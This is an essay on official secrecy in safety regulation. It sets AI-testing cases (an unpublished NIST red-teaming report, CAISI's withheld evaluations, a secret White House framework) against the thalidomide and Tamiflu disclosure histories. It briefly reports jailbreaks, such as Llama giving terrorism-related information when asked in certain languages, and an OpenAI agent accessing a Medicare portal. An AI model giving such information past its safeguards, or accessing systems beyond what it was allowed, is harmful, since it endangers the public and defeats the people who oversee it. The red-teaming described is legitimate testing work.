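Banking provides some evidence that confidential supervision can work. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation publishes the number of banks on its list of problem banks but not their names. The list peaked at 888 banks in early 2011. From 2011 to 2013, 167 American banks failed. Even if all of them had been on the list, more than four in five of the listed banks did not fail in those years, though some survived only by merging with stronger ones. This does not prove that supervision saved them, because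 the economy was improving and, as with the confidential reviews of nuclear plants, nobody knows how many would have recovered anyway.

A clearer success began in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA reviewed the application in confidence, and the law then let the company start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, thought the safety data were inadequate. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, while the company complained to her superiors. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given out samples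 for testing.

Kelsey had the application and the power to block it, and she used that power without public pressure. Americans learned what she had done only in July 1962, from a newspaper. Congress then abolished the 60-day rule, so companies had to wait for the FDA's approval however long it took. But Kelsey also relied on published evidence. In February 1961 she had read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug. The company had not told her about it, and she used the letter to demand more evidence.

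## How official secrecy has changed public engagement

The letter that helped Frances Kelsey came from a doctor who had no part in the FDA's review. Regulators could lose help like this if secrecy leads outsiders to believe that nobody will listen. Secrecy could also provoke people to demand the evidence and a say in what officials do with it. People who give up usually leave no record, unlike those who sue, so the known cases probably overstate how often secrecy provokes people to act.

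A prediction that secrecy will make the public distrustful is not evidence that anyone petitioned, sued, testified or stopped taking part. Commentators often make this prediction, and they may be right.

### The red-teaming report that never came out

In autumn 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence invited the public to attack AI models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enter and that 457 people enrolled. Their tasks included getting a meal planner to give harmful advice and a film guide to reveal spoilers.

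The organisers invited some of the highest scorers to a second round that October at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers took part over two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. They attacked products from four companies, including Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's avatar generator, and found 139 new ways round the safeguards. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers also tested NIST's own list of AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to use.

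They wrote up the results, but nobody published the report, as Wired revealed in August 2025. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that officials had held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said that releasing such work had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment. A political motive is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

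Concern about misuse could have justified removing part of the report, since some of the attacks presumably still worked, but not withholding the criticism of NIST's risk categories, which other testers could have used immediately.

Participants responded outside official channels. One noted in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, that the report had been due around January 2025, invited readers to "draw your own conclusions", and welcomed Wired's story. The organisers described the exercise at the same conference a year later, but Kennedy and colleagues gave no detailed results in their paper and still referred to NIST in the second round as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

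The official process hardly changed. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for this kind of red-teaming, but the report stayed unpublished. Nobody seems to have checked whether the 457 volunteers became less willing to help again. The organisers still recommend public exercises and cite Singapore, whose government ran a similar one with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 and is following up on what it learned.

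### What the American testing centre publishes

NIST also houses the government's main centre for testing AI models. In early 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it tested models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers. On 5 May it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

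The announcement disappeared within a week. On 11 May its link showed the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page", and it later redirected to the centre's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, offered an explanation. Unnamed people said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI security. After President Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented it. The newspaper linked this to national-security concerns and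 to a struggle over which officials would control testing. Security is a weak reason for removing the announcement itself, which had been public for days and contained no test results.

By then the centre had published few of its evaluations. Even if its count of more than 40 included its reports on Chinese models, the public had seen no more than about one in eight. The separate reports on its public record divide sharply by the developer's country:

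| | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| As the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both tested with the UK institute in 2024 | None |
| As CAISI, under President Trump | No separate report | Several early DeepSeek models; Kimi K2 Thinking; DeepSeek V4 Pro; Kimi K3, tested with the UK institute |

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Developers such as DeepSeek let anyone download their models, so the centre can test them without asking permission or signing a confidentiality agreement. Tracking competition between the United States and China is also one of the centre's tasks, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). But the two reports from 2024 show that American developers can agree to publication.

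Americans can still learn something about American models from CAISI's reports on Chinese ones, because CAISI uses American models for comparison. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives readers more information, but its comparison of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with American models is uneven. Each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached an average of 28.5 steps, and the two most capable completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but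 they left Kimi K3's on and reported that these did not stop it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the American models' safeguards would have worked.

The centre released this report on 23 July, weeks after officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing, so the order either had exceptions or did not last. By 8 November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the same story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

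Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a private partner. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, along with results for about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a dangerous use.

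Reporters have best documented the response of the companies whose models the centre tests. OpenAI discussed the importance of preserving the centre's powers with administration officials, and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI already had contacts in the administration, while people outside the industry who wanted the reports back had no comparable way to ask for them. In this case, secrecy shifted influence towards companies that already had access.

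### The White House's unpublished testing framework

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency share responsibility for that process, according to the Brennan Center. The order set the same deadline for a voluntary framework, which it did not classify. Under the framework, developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model before anyone else outside the company received it. The framework would also allow the selection of "trusted partners" for early access.

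On 3 August an unnamed official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not say what was in it. The official conceded that it was unclassified but added, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The government also withheld the framework's legal basis and the names of the companies that had agreed to it.

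The security case for this secrecy came mostly from Reed Albergotti, a commentator at Semafor. He argued that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start in understanding new models. That could help it with offensive and defensive hacking, so it would want to keep what it learns private. He also thought critics overestimated what officials were hiding, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He conceded that drug approvals and car safety tests are not secret, and that a wholly secret process inspires little confidence.

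This argument supports hiding test results and the classified thresholds, but it gives little reason to hide the rules for taking part, since a hostile government would gain little from learning how a company becomes a trusted partner. If the framework contains as little as Albergotti suspects, publishing it would do even less harm.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that details useful to an attacker should stay secret, but wanted narrow restrictions instead of a hidden process. An official evaluation is supposed to provide a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If a model later causes harm, the evaluation can also help a business that built on it learn whether the fault lay in the model or in how the business used it. Outsiders get neither benefit when they don't know the criteria, the evaluators or the results. They may also suspect favouritism when officials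 approve a model and political punishment when officials block one.

Cato also predicts that secrecy could increase public distrust. Polls show that Americans want companies to publish test results, but nobody appears to have measured trust before and after the White House's decision.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent freedom-of-information requests to four agencies. It asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, but not the classified thresholds. Deana El-Mallawany, one of the non-profit's lawyers, states in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026) that the National Cyber Director's office replied ten days later and blamed limited resources for the delay.

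Official secrecy about AI testing led to a federal lawsuit on 1 September that sought a quick court order. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists supporting declarations from several people, including Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Justin Hendrix, editor of the website Tech Policy Press.

The complaint gives one side's account, but two of its arguments go beyond a general complaint about secrecy:

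- The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control order, which led the company to suspend worldwide access to two of its models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.
- Secrecy may hinder safety work. After the attack on Hugging Face, developers and evaluators began working on ways to prevent another. They can't tell whether the government already tests for the same failure, or whether its hidden requirements conflict with their repairs.

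The lawsuit has changed how officials respond more than what they disclose. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the case, then sent a letter declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The group got an answer it could challenge, which the red-teaming volunteers did not, but it did not get the framework.

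The public has learned a few other details, largely from reporters. The White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Politico reported that it would cover only American developers' top products. The dispute over the UK institute's access then showed outsiders a little of how the administration applies its policy. A developer outside the arrangement still can't learn from any of this how to join it.

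### Evidence heard in private in Australia

An official inquiry can keep some evidence secret without hiding that the evidence exists. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and notification came late. Australia's inquiry into the access heard some evidence in public and some in private.

A closed session makes sense when a witness has to describe a weakness that someone could still exploit. That reason doesn't apply to the dates when each organisation learned of the access and told another, because an attacker can't use them. Late notice also prevents people from asking about an event until they are told of it, whereas people who know about a closed inquiry can ask why it is sitting in private.

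### How reviewers obtained the Tamiflu trials

In the 2000s many governments stockpiled Tamiflu, an influenza drug made by the Swiss company Roche, in case of a pandemic. The UK spent £424 million on it. Governments hoped it would prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. Much of the evidence for these benefits came from a 2003 paper that pooled ten trials funded by Roche, eight of which had never been published in full.

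Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on that paper in 2006. Three years later Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, used the comment form on Cochrane's website to ask how the reviewers could depend on eight trials they had not seen. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, had no good answer, so he asked the researchers who wrote the paper for the data, and they referred him to Roche.

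Roche offered Jefferson data if he signed a confidentiality agreement with a clause that would have kept the agreement itself secret. He refused. In December 2009 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, published an updated review that no longer endorsed the claim about complications, along with its joint investigation with Channel 4 News. Roche then promised the full study reports but sent only the first part of each.

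The reviewers turned to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which approves many drugs for the European Union. An earlier complaint had done much to make the agency willing to release trial reports. In 2007, two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre asked for the reports on two slimming drugs, and the agency refused in order to protect the makers' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman examined the documents, found nothing commercially confidential in them, and in 2010 pressed the agency to release them. The agency released the documents and widened its access policy.

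Jefferson's team benefited in 2011, when the agency sent it more than 25,000 pages on Tamiflu. These were also incomplete, partly because the agency did not hold every section of the reports. By requesting them, the reviewers found a gap in the agency's own files that no one outside the agency would have learned about under tiered disclosure.

By then the campaign had spread well beyond the reviewers:

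- The *BMJ* published its correspondence with Roche and with health authorities, so that readers could see who had refused what.
- Peter Gøtzsche, one of the two researchers who had complained to the Ombudsman, called in 2012 for a boycott of Roche's products. Few people seem to have joined it.
- The AllTrials campaign, launched in January 2013, demanded the registration and reporting of all clinical trials. Tens of thousands of people signed its petition.
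- The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took evidence on the stockpile, and in January 2014 criticised the routine withholding of trial results from doctors and researchers.

Roche gave the reviewers the full reports in 2013. Their new review, published in April 2014, covered 20 Tamiflu trials. In adults the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found that it caused nausea and vomiting, but found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that it prevented pneumonia. In a 2015 *Lancet* analysis funded by a grant from Roche, Joanna Dobson and colleagues found fewer hospital admissions and chest infections with the drug among patients who definitely had influenza. The two sides still disagreed, but both could now test their claims against the same trials.

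The agency meanwhile decided to publish trial reports without waiting for requests. It held a workshop in 2012 and issued a draft policy in 2013, which drew more than a thousand comments. Two American companies, AbbVie and InterMune, sued to stop the agency from releasing their reports. In 2014 the agency proposed to let outsiders read the reports only on a screen, without saving or printing them. Researchers and the Ombudsman objected, and the agency dropped the restriction for academic and other non-commercial users.

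Under the policy the agency adopted that October, companies propose redactions of commercially confidential information and the agency decides whether to accept them. The first reports went online in October 2016. Public pressure had helped win the policy, but two years later the agency suspended most publication because Brexit was forcing it to move from London to Amsterdam. It did not resume publication for drugs with new active ingredients until 2023.

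Tamiflu was one of several causes of this change. The slimming-drug complaint came first, and the antidepressant studies had already shown how badly journals could mislead doctors. The Tamiflu campaign left a detailed record of outsiders entering an official process because someone withheld evidence, and of officials then changing their rules.

Several circumstances helped the researchers. Hayashi could name the missing trials because the 2003 paper listed them. The agency held many of the reports and had a legal duty to consider requests for them. When it refused, researchers could appeal to an Ombudsman, who could read the documents and judge whether the agency's stated reason was true. Governments had also spent a lot of public money on the drug, which gave legislators a reason to ask questions.

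Protect Democracy has some of the same advantages. It knows that the framework exists and which offices to ask, and officials have conceded that the document is unclassified. A court can also inspect the document in private, much as the Ombudsman did with the trial reports. Someone who wants CAISI's unpublished evaluations has a harder task, because the centre has never published a full list of the models it has tested. Even with a list, the requester would face the federal exemption for confidential business information.

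The other difference is time. Seven years passed between Hayashi's comment and the first reports published under the new policy. Doctors were still prescribing Tamiflu then, so the evidence remained useful. AI developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a seven-year campaign would end far too late to influence the release of any of today's models.
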